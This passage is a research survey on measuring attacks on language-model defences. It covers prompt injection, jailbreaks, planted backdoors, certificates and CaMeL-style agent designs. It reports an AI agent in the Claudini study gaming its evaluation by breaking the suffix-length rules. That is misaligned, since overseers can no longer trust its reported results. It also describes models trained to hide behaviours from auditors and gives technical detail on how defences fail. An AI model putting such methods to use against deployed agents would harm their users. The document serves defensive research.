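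These rates probably overstate the danger to Gemini's users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the model, and the model may follow a harmless request more readily than a harmful one. In a small test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with those defences on, a version of their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2. That test used the open-weight GLM-5.3 as the attacker instead of Argon.

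#### AI systems that write the attack program

An AI system can also improve the program that searches for attacks. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites an entire jailbreak program, runs it and keeps the changes that raise its score. The coding assistants in *Locks Tested Without Burglars* also read a defence's source code first. The paper reports that this raised success rates by up to 50–60% across Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT.

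In *Claudini*, AI agents designed gradient algorithms that also did well against Meta-SecAlign. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best of these algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed the algorithms on unrelated models, where the task was to make the model output random tokens.

So gradients can break a defence that was supposed to be hard for GCG-style attacks. But the task suited gradient-based attacks unusually well, because the attacker's whole goal was to make the model print one fixed word, and the program maximized the probability of that word. If the goal were a tool call several steps later, making the target phrase likely would again not guarantee the behaviour the attacker wanted.

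The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined and tuned published methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library of earlier attacks. Once real improvements ran out, it also began to game the evaluation, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. These tricks didn't help in tests on unseen targets. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence.

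### A reply from the designers of Meta-SecAlign

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has coauthors who designed StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and one who had helped break those defenses. They accept the result and blame two features of Meta-SecAlign's training. It used only weak, fixed attacks, and it penalized the model for drifting from the undefended version, even on inputs where the undefended version obeys the attacker.

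Their new training objective instead compares the model with an ideal one that ignores injections completely:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{injected}})=\pi_{\text{undefended}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here π is the probability distribution over replies. No such ideal model exists, but its replies are easy to calculate during training by giving the undefended model the same input without the injection. Chen and colleagues also trained on much stronger attacks. For each training example, a language model made 240 attempts to hijack the current version of the model being trained, which then trained on the best attempt. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that adversarial training worked for image classifiers only when it optimized attacks inside the training loop, as Chen and colleagues did.

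Chen and colleagues then ran the search attack from the 2025 audit on 80 AgentDojo tasks, with up to 800 attempts each. It succeeded on 81.3% of tasks against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version and 8.8% against the new version. Meta-SecAlign had therefore reduced the number of broken tasks by two, and the new training had reduced it by 58. Meta-SecAlign had looked much more effective against the fixed attack, which succeeded 2.2% of the time on the full benchmark, compared with 26.9% for the undefended model. Performance on ordinary tasks did not decline.

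The new version was also hard for other attackers to break. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to attack a particular defence, using only the target's outputs. It succeeded within ten attempts on 94.0% of a set of instruction-following tasks against the Meta-SecAlign version and on 1.8% against the new one. The ten attempts exclude training, which took roughly 15,000 attempts on other examples.

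This is much better evidence of robustness than Meta-SecAlign had, because the attacks in the final test differed from the one used in training and had already broken its predecessor. The evidence still depends on the attackers available. The search used Gemini-2.5 Pro, and the results from Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a newer model could find more attacks. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no access to the weights, although they have published them. They argue that gradient attacks produce unreadable text that a simple filter can catch. They report better resistance to GCG but did not test the algorithms from *Claudini*.

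### The dispute over cost

Chen and colleagues also found that their defence raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. People disagree about whether that increase counts as security.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately give the attacker plenty of computation, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They accept that some real security rests on computational limits, since nobody can break good encryption with existing machines. But they think a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers nothing comparable.

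Their own data support them. Against Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 attempts with no defence and at most 46 with any of the defences, so even the best defence only raised the median to about three and a half times as many attempts. These medians exclude tasks that the search never broke. An attacker may also need to find an injection only once. In the 2026 competition, a single family of nearly identical injections worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. If an injection costs $34.90 to find and works on a thousand people, it costs about 3.5 cents per victim.

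Human attackers are also inexpensive. Prize money came to about $2.80 per successful attack in the 2025 competition and $4.60 in the 2026 one, although most of the work was unpaid and most successes were against weaker models.

One argument for counting cost is that a thief who expects to gain $20 from one person won't spend $35 on the attack. Many attackers also lack the skill or patience to run a search. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks. If the $34.90 figure averages only successful attacks, it understates the protection, because it leaves out the money spent on the 73 of 80 tasks that the attacker never broke.

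Repeated attempts on a live system also give the defender time to notice and respond. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this as a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker then chooses how much effort to spend. In one calculation where attacks are very cheap, the defender does best to put all additional investment into faster response. This cuts the expected time the system stays compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Faster response also makes attacks less profitable, so the attacker puts in less effort. The numbers depend on assumed costs, but the mechanism is plausible.

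It works only if the defender responds. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that most defences learn nothing from the attacks they block, while the attacker learns from every failure, and it proposes a defence that updates itself as attacks arrive. Attackers can also practise unobserved. *Learning to Inject* notes that they can optimize offline in an environment they control and can fully observe. Anyone can do this with an open model, or with their own account on a commercial agent if the provider doesn't look for it.

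The cost of finding an attack therefore protects against one-off attacks for small gains, but offers little protection when an injection is reusable or the target is valuable. It doesn't make a system robust, because the successful inputs still exist and someone else may find them more cheaply. A cost estimate based on one attacking model can also become outdated as soon as a stronger model is available.

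## Tests of the attack itself

Nasr and colleagues exposed weak attacks by building stronger ones, which takes more time and skill than many evaluators have. Testing the attack itself is often easier. An evaluator can check the search for signs of malfunction, or run the attack on a target with known weaknesses.

### Five warning signs and a counterexample

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should not occur if a gradient attack on an image classifier is working properly:

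- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps. Extra steps should only help, so the longer search has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information plus the gradients.
- An attack with no limit on how far it may change the image sometimes fails. Without a limit, the attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else.
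- Random sampling of the allowed changes, with 100,000 tries or more, finds successful images where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.

An evaluator can check for all five without knowing how robust the classifier is. The limit on changes to the input has no exact counterpart in text, but the comparison between black-box and white-box attacks also applies to language models. On Qwen3-4B, for example, TAP beat GCG with less access to the model, which suggests that GCG was searching badly.

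Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case of obfuscated gradients, but other researchers began to treat the list as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that did so. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add. PNI's designers had reported none of the five signs.

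Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without PNI on attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 levels, PNI raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, as EOT does, accuracy with PNI fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Every version of PNI they tested showed the same pattern under PGD. The noise had made the gradients harder to follow and the network slightly less robust. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but say it may still miss some cases.

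### Measurements taken during the search

The warning signs compare the final results of different attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead measures what a single gradient attack does while it runs. It defines six indicators, each with a fix.

| Failure | What the indicator detects | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or calculating it produces an error | Use a smooth stand-in (BPDA) |
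| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the image change the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradients (EOT) |
| Discarded success | The search found a successful image but returned a later, unsuccessful one | Return the best image found |
| Search stopped too early | In the last ten steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | Take more or larger steps |
| Attack on a simplified model | The image fools the model used for the search but not the real system | Attack the whole system |
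| Search stuck in a bad region | The attack fails even with no limit on changes | Use a different loss |

Discarding successes was a common programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

The indicators were tested on seven defences, and other researchers had already shown most of the original evaluations to be wrong. At least one indicator flagged each original evaluation, and repairing the evaluations lowered robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. Defensive distillation, one of the seven, trained the classifier to give such extreme outputs that the gradient calculation became numerically unstable. Using the raw class scores instead reduced its robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. No indicator flagged the PGD tests of an undefended classifier and an adversarially trained one, but two sound evaluations are too few to estimate the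 indicators' false alarm rate.

Pintor and colleagues also ran an automated version of PGD on six newer models with reported robustness. Even with no limit on how much it could change an image, the attack failed on two to ten of the ten images checked per model. They therefore call these evaluations unreliable. These failures don't show how far the measured accuracies, which ranged from 47% to 90%, would fall under a better attack, because a search may get stuck far from the original image and still work well close to it.

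Several of these checks also apply to language models. In Neyroud and Corley's attack on LLaDA, counting only the final prompts discarded some successes. The oscillating loss on diffusion models is an example of instability. GCG's most common failure, where the model writes the target phrase but gives no harmful help, is similar to attacking a simplified model. An evaluator who records how often this happens can distinguish failed searches from searches that met the wrong objective.

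Even if no indicator detects a problem, a stronger attack may exist. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### Planted weaknesses in image classifiers

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a classifier that is certain to have a weakness. They keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last, so the modified version should obstruct the attack in much the same way as the original. For each test image, they then draw two groups of random variations: some well within the limit on changes, and others exactly at the limit. A new last layer g learns to tell the groups apart, using the features f* that the other layers compute:

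$$h(x)=g\big(f^{*}(x)\big)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{for the original and the variations well within the limit}\\ 1 & \text{for the variations at the limit}\end{cases}$$

If g separates the groups perfectly, every variation at the limit is a successful attack on h, because it is an allowed change that alters the label. The team then runs the original attack on h. If g makes any mistakes, the team skips that image. The test score is the share of images for which the original attack finds a successful change, planted or not, and the attack passes if it scores at least 95%.

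A high score means little if successful changes are easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. They can make the test harder by adding variations that must keep the original label, or easier by planting more successful ones. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random changes then succeed nearly as often, the test has not shown that the attack can search.

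Defences with a detector need two tests. In the first, the attack must find a successful image that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything on the new task, so in the second test the attack must find a successful image that the detector rejects.

#### What the test caught and missed

The team applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences. For the other two, the test led to new breaks:

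- One attack found a successful change for only 4% of images. A programming error had let the model's internal statistics change during the attack. Correcting it and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score, and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.
- The other attack ignored the defence's detector, and scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99%. It reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

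Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had it target the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The modified classifier makes no mistakes on the original images, so the test could not reveal this flaw. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the team could not make the test harder.

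An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 95%, perhaps because even better attacks exist. The study shows that the test catches most bad evaluations, but it does not show how often the test would reject a good one, because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed.

### Planted weaknesses in language models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, shortly before GCG appeared. They first tried two older attacks on the safety-trained model Vicuna: ARCA, which searches over discrete tokens, and GBDA, which uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. With 30 tokens under the attacker's control, ARCA made Vicuna produce toxic words in at most 8% of cases, and GBDA in at most 1%. The team then built tests with known solutions to find out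 whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak.

The researchers put token sequences in front of short Wikipedia passages, trying every possible sequence or a random million. For some passages, the small model GPT-2 nearly always continued in the same way but occasionally produced something else. The researchers chose rare continuations that about one sequence in a million produced, then tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced them. The target continuations were harmless, but the attacks still had to control the model's output. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, including when they could use more tokens than the known solution needed.

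| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

For comparison, trying 256,000 random sequences, the number of candidates in an original GCG run, would solve about 23% of tests with solutions this rare. The older attacks were too weak to support a claim about Vicuna's robustness. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack could break models like Vicuna, and GCG broke it later in 2023.

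#### Hidden triggers

More recent tests often plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 received models with planted triggers, along with the outputs those triggers caused, and had to work out the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GCG's best run produced the required output 98.7% of the time, but the phrases it found scored 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, barely above the 0.14 for random guesses. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that gradient-based methods struggled to reconstruct triggers in such competitions.

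The two scores measure different abilities. A red team wants any input that causes the behaviour, and GCG passed by that standard. But many other inputs evidently produced the same output in these models, so the 98.7% is not evidence that GCG can find a rare weakness.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger set of about 800 models with planted backdoors. None of its three gradient-based methods recovered a planted trigger, and the searches found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. A simple look-up did better. It tested about 24,000 random tokens and the trigger itself, one at a time, and the trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. This comparison favours the look-up, because the researchers had included the trigger among its candidates, while GCG had to search among strings of five tokens.

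The results also show two ways a planted test can fail. In one model, 97% of random tokens caused the unwanted behaviour, so finding the trigger did not show that the attack worked. In another, the best planted trigger for making the model's tone negative worked only 8% of the time. Before using a planted weakness, an evaluator should check that it works reliably and that random inputs rarely cause the same behaviour.

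#### Tests for auditing agents and trained attackers

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for AI agents that audit other models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and trained them not to admit it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best added tool, which used a second model to write varied text for the target to continue. Tools that examined the model's activations did worse than the best black-box tools.

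The design measures an auditor's sensitivity, the share of known problems the auditor finds, just as a planted test does for an attack. However, identifying a behaviour differs from finding an input that causes it.

*GPT-Red* (2026) trains a language model to attack other models. To test the attacker, it takes scenarios for which human red-teamers had written attacks, removes those attacks and has the attacker write new ones. If the human attack worked on the same target, the evaluator knows that the target has a natural weakness, without having to plant one.

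### Controls for the gradient, the target and the budget

An evaluator can test whether the gradient is useful by replacing the candidates it suggests with random ones and keeping everything else the same. Hofer and colleagues found that random candidates did at least as well against an agent based on Qwen. When random candidates do as well, a null result from the gradient-based attack is no more informative than one from a random search that keeps its best candidates.

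*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) uses a similar control for an attack that relies on written feedback. The attack ranks earlier prompts by their loss, and a language model uses the ranking to suggest improvements. Reversing the ranking reversed the advice and lowered the success rate, so the ranking contained useful information.

Running the attack on a vulnerable model tests the whole system, including the judge. The best choice is usually the same model without its defence, because success on a very different model may not carry over. GCG's success on Vicuna doesn't show that it can search effectively on a reasoning model. Older versions of a model are another option. When *GPT-Red* replayed attacks saved from training, they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on newer ones. The replay confirms that the saved attacks work, but new attacks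 could still do better on the newer models.

The evaluator should also plot ASR against the attack budget. In *AutoDojo*, raising the number of search rounds from 2 to 12 increased the overall ASR from 26.0% to 30.8%. The rate levelled off by the sixth round in the banking and Slack settings, but most of the successes in the travel setting came later. Even a level curve does not prove that the attacker has found every injection that works. When *AutoDojo* told the attacker which user tasks each injection had worked on, instead of only the total, the ASR in the travel setting rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

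Finally, an evaluator can check whether prompts with lower losses succeed more often. To do this, the evaluator saves prompts with a wide range of losses, samples several replies to each and compares their success rates. On LLaDA, the one successful version of a request had one of the highest losses. The check requires some successes, so after a null result the evaluator has to run it on a vulnerable model or use a judge that gives partial credit.

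The table shows what an evaluator may conclude from the most common patterns.

| Pattern | Reading allowed |
|---|---|
| The attack misses most planted weaknesses and finds no real ones | The attack is weak, and the null result says little about the target |
| The attack finds most planted weaknesses, random search finds few, and neither finds real ones | Weaknesses similar to the planted ones are probably rare in the target |
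| The attack and random search both find most planted weaknesses | The test is too easy to show whether the attack can search |
| The attack also fails on the undefended model | The result is no evidence that the defence works |
| A black-box attack succeeds where the gradient attack fails | The target is vulnerable and the gradient attack is weak |
| Random candidates do as well as gradient-guided ones | The gradient adds little on this target, which may still be vulnerable |
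| Success is still rising when the budget runs out | The final rate applies only to that budget |
| Success levels off | This attack has little more to find, but another attack or better feedback might |
| The loss falls but success stays at zero | The objective may be wrong, or the target may resist after the point the loss measures |
| The loss does not fall | The optimization failed, so the objective remains untested |
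| No warning sign or failure indicator appears | The attack has none of the faults tested for, but may have others |

### How sensitivity changes a null result

Suppose an attack finds 12 of 50 planted weaknesses, a sensitivity of 24%, and then succeeds on none of 50 real cases. Let v be the share of real cases that are vulnerable and s the attack's sensitivity. The attack succeeds on a randomly chosen case with probability sv, so the chance of no successes in n independent cases is (1 − sv)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on v is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

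$$v_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

For a perfect attack (s = 1), the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%. With s = 0.24, it is 0.058/0.24 ≈ 24%, so the same null result allows about four times as many vulnerable cases. To lower the bound to 5.8% with this attack, the evaluator would need about 213 real cases without a success.

The bound soon becomes useless with even weaker attacks. If an attack with ARCA's sensitivity of 11.1% failed in all 50 cases, up to 52% of cases could still be vulnerable. With GBDA's sensitivity of 3.1%, the formula gives a value above 100%, so every case could be vulnerable.

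The calculation treats the 24% sensitivity as known, but that estimate comes from only 50 planted cases. A standard 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 14% to 37%. The bound on vulnerable cases is 41% at the low end of that interval and 16% at the high end.

It also assumes that planted and natural weaknesses are equally hard to find, but planted ones may be harder. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that nothing in a model's ordinary behaviour reveals a backdoor's trigger, so a tester would have to guess it. Natural jailbreaks often come in families of similar wordings, which makes them easier for a search to find. If planted weaknesses are harder to find, the attack's sensitivity to natural ones is above 24% and the bound is too high.

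Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the bound too low. According to *OpenAnt* (2026), AI systems that look for security flaws in code do substantially worse on realistic flaws than on synthetic ones. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not.

*AuditBench* shows how much the method of planting can matter. Its auditing agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded in only 22.2% of runs when the models learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and received the stronger training. If an attack's sensitivity varied that much, no successes in 50 cases would give a bound of 11% or 26%, depending on which models the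 evaluator used to test the attack.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of weakness. The 12 weaknesses found in the example might all be of one kind that the attack always finds, and the other 38 of a kind it never finds. The null result would then limit the first kind to 5.8% of real cases but place no limit on the second.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by testing on natural weaknesses they have already confirmed. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) recommends this for AI systems that review code, using an organisation's own past vulnerabilities. A red team could similarly keep a copy of the model from before a fix and check whether its attack rediscovers the jailbreak that prompted the fix. But because someone has already found these weaknesses, they may be easier to find than the ones that remain.

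## Attacks with extra access, and formal guarantees

Testing an attack on known weaknesses shows how often it misses them, but a better attack may still exist. An evaluator can instead try to bound what any attacker could achieve by giving the attack more power than real attackers have, proving that small changes to a prompt can't alter the outcome, or building the system to limit the damage even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

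### Relaxed attacks

A relaxed attack may change things that a user can't, such as embeddings, internal activations or weights. These vary continuously, so a program can follow the gradient in small steps instead of swapping tokens. Let A be the set of prompts that real attackers could write, and B a larger set that contains A, such as all sequences of embedding vectors. Then

$$\sup_{a\in A}s(a)\le\sup_{b\in B}s(b)$$

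A relaxed attack searches over embeddings, including those of every text prompt. If no embedding attack can succeed, no text prompt can either. A failed search doesn't prove this, because it may have missed an attack that works. It is still better evidence of robustness than a failed GCG run, because searching over embeddings is easier. If the relaxed attack succeeds, the model may still be robust to text prompts, since the successful embeddings may not correspond to any real text.

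Che and colleagues measured how well this works on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had used eight "unlearning" methods to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from the model. Five attacks changed only the input, and six changed embeddings, activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
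|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, looked almost perfect against input attacks. Tampering showed that the model still had most of the knowledge, although it did not show that any prompt could extract it. TAR resisted tampering best, but it also left the model barely fluent.

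The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what input attacks can achieve, but the exceptions show that it is not a strict bound. The input attacks may also have been weak, in which case better prompts could produce more exceptions.

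Tampering attacks also helped predict which models were vulnerable to prompt attacks. Predictions based on four attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the worst-case success of input attacks, which rose to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. But all the models came from one base model, and a similar experiment on jailbreaks had only nine models, too few to establish a reliable correlation.

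Relaxed attacks often succeed too easily to be useful as bounds. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence it tested. The successful embeddings were very close to the original ones, so limiting the distance would not have weakened the attacks much. The paper let the attacker change only some coordinates of each embedding, for example 112 of 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. This makes it possible to compare defences, but the attack no longer provides a bound, because swapping a real token usually changes nearly all the coordinates and the restricted set therefore doesn't contain every prompt.

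Faster tests may rank models just as well as slower ones, though an evaluator cannot tell from a ranking whether the safest model is safe enough. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 33 open models with an ensemble of six methods, which tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. Across model families, sending the plain request gave the ranking closest to the ensemble's, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two proxies, forcing the start of the reply and embedding attacks, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 respectively. Embedding attacks took about five seconds per request, compared with 29 minutes for the ensemble, but they ranked models better than plain requests only when the test used fewer than about 50 requests.

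### Certificates

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. For image classifiers, the usual method is randomized smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half, no change shorter than

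$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is its Euclidean distance. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, this allows a change of about 1.5 levels out of 255 in each. The guarantee covers every attacker within that radius, with or without gradients. But it applies only to the smoothed system, and only with a chosen level of confidence, because the system estimates p by sampling.

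Gaussian noise has no direct counterpart for text, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. That framework removes random parts of the prompt instead. In the simplest version of this idea, each copy keeps k of the prompt's n tokens, and a safety filter votes on the copies. If the attacker changes r tokens, the probability that a copy contains none of them is

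$$\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If the prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 10, changing five tokens affects about 42% of copies, so a filter that flags at least 92% of copies of the original prompt will still flag a majority after the change. Changing 20 tokens, the length of a GCG suffix, affects about 90% of copies, which rules out a certificate. Certifying against 20 changes would require each copy to keep at most three tokens, from which a filter could hardly tell what the user had asked.

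Erase-and-check handles suffixes better. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, a filter checks the prompt with its last 0, 1, 2, ..., 20 tokens removed, and rejects it if any version looks harmful. One of these versions is the original request, so adding a suffix can't help if the filter recognizes that request as harmful. This takes only 21 checks. But if the attacker can insert 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, there are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose which 20 of the resulting 120 tokens to remove. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request.

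SmoothLLM randomly alters copies of a prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. The success of GCG and PAIR declined exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε.

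The certificate limits only the risk from a single attempt, and an attacker can resubmit the prompt. The value of ε also comes from known attacks. A GCG string may stop working after a few typing errors, but a persuasive paragraph usually keeps its meaning. The certificate covers only attacks that satisfy its assumption, so an adaptive attacker would look for one that doesn't.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model's robustness to weight changes to derive a bound on its robustness to embedding changes. A change to the embeddings can have the same effect on the model's activations as a change to the weights, so a model that tolerates all small weight changes also tolerates some small embedding changes. This protects against some token swaps, but according to the paper, others exceed the certified radius.

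### Guarantees by system design

A designer can also accept that injections will fool the model, and limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. CaMeL, introduced in 2025, uses two language models. One, the planner, sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program that makes the tool calls. The other reads emails and web pages but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check each tool call against a security policy before it runs.

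In the earlier calendar example, the planner might write a program that reads the event, has the second model extract the guests' names, and shows them to the user. The program contains no call that sends an email, so no text in the calendar can cause it to send one. A gradient search for an injection that sends the email would fail because no such injection exists.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new branches. The policies address a different attack, which corrupts a value inside a legitimate program, such as the recipient of a payment.

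#### How much the guarantees assume

The guarantee requires a trustworthy user request, correct data labels, suitable policies and an error-free interpreter. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe two ways that secrets can leak from CaMeL despite its policies. In the first, a program changes a variable only if an account balance is below some threshold. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when it changes, so an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. The second leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop. Whether the policy blocks a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest.

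Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that rules out the first kind of leak. It still lets a plan mark untrusted data as trusted, because some tasks require this, and the proof can't show that doing so is wise.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if injections leak nothing that the imaginary agent wouldn't also leak. Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool an injection could call as soon as it reads untrusted text. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses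 every step, or harmful actions that leak nothing. An agent that can do nothing also meets the standard, so the designer has to measure usefulness separately.

#### The loss of usefulness

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's result of 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack, compared with 84% without the defence. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested FIDES, which plans one action at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner. With policy checks on, the tests found no genuine successful injections, but FIDES completed far fewer tasks.

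*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo understates how much defenses reduce task completion, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark do. The table shows the share of tasks completed, under attack in the first row and without an attack in the others.

| Defence and tasks | Model | No defence | With defence | Source |
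|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | o3 | 84% | 77% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| FIDES, AgentDojo office work | GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, AgentDojo travel | GPT-4o | 70% | 41% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, AgentDojo banking | GPT-4o | 99% | 53% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, AgentDojo Slack | GPT-4o | 93% | 48% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | Li and colleagues |

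How many tasks an agent can still complete also depends on the policies. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policy checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of tasks, about half as many as with the checks off. Their own agent completed roughly as many tasks as CaMeL without checks, and attacks on it succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

CaMeL reduces task success less for better models. In an industrial benchmark where several agents work together, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running each agent under CaMeL without policies reduced task success by 21.6 points on average across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. A better planner can anticipate more situations, but it still can't plan for instructions it must read first.

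#### Attacks outside the guarantee

In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user asked the agent to pay according to instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Because the user had authorized the agent to follow the file, tracking where the data came from could not distinguish a real bill from a fake one. On a similar task, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which gave the attacker almost as much freedom as an ordinary agent would.

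An attacker can also steer a legitimate program down a harmful branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make the agent click the advertisement, because the plan already included closing cookie notices. Pixel changes found with gradients also fooled the model that read the screen, and a second model that checked its output did not catch them. The design kept up to 57% of undefended performance when success with any of five plans counted, and 28% with one plan.

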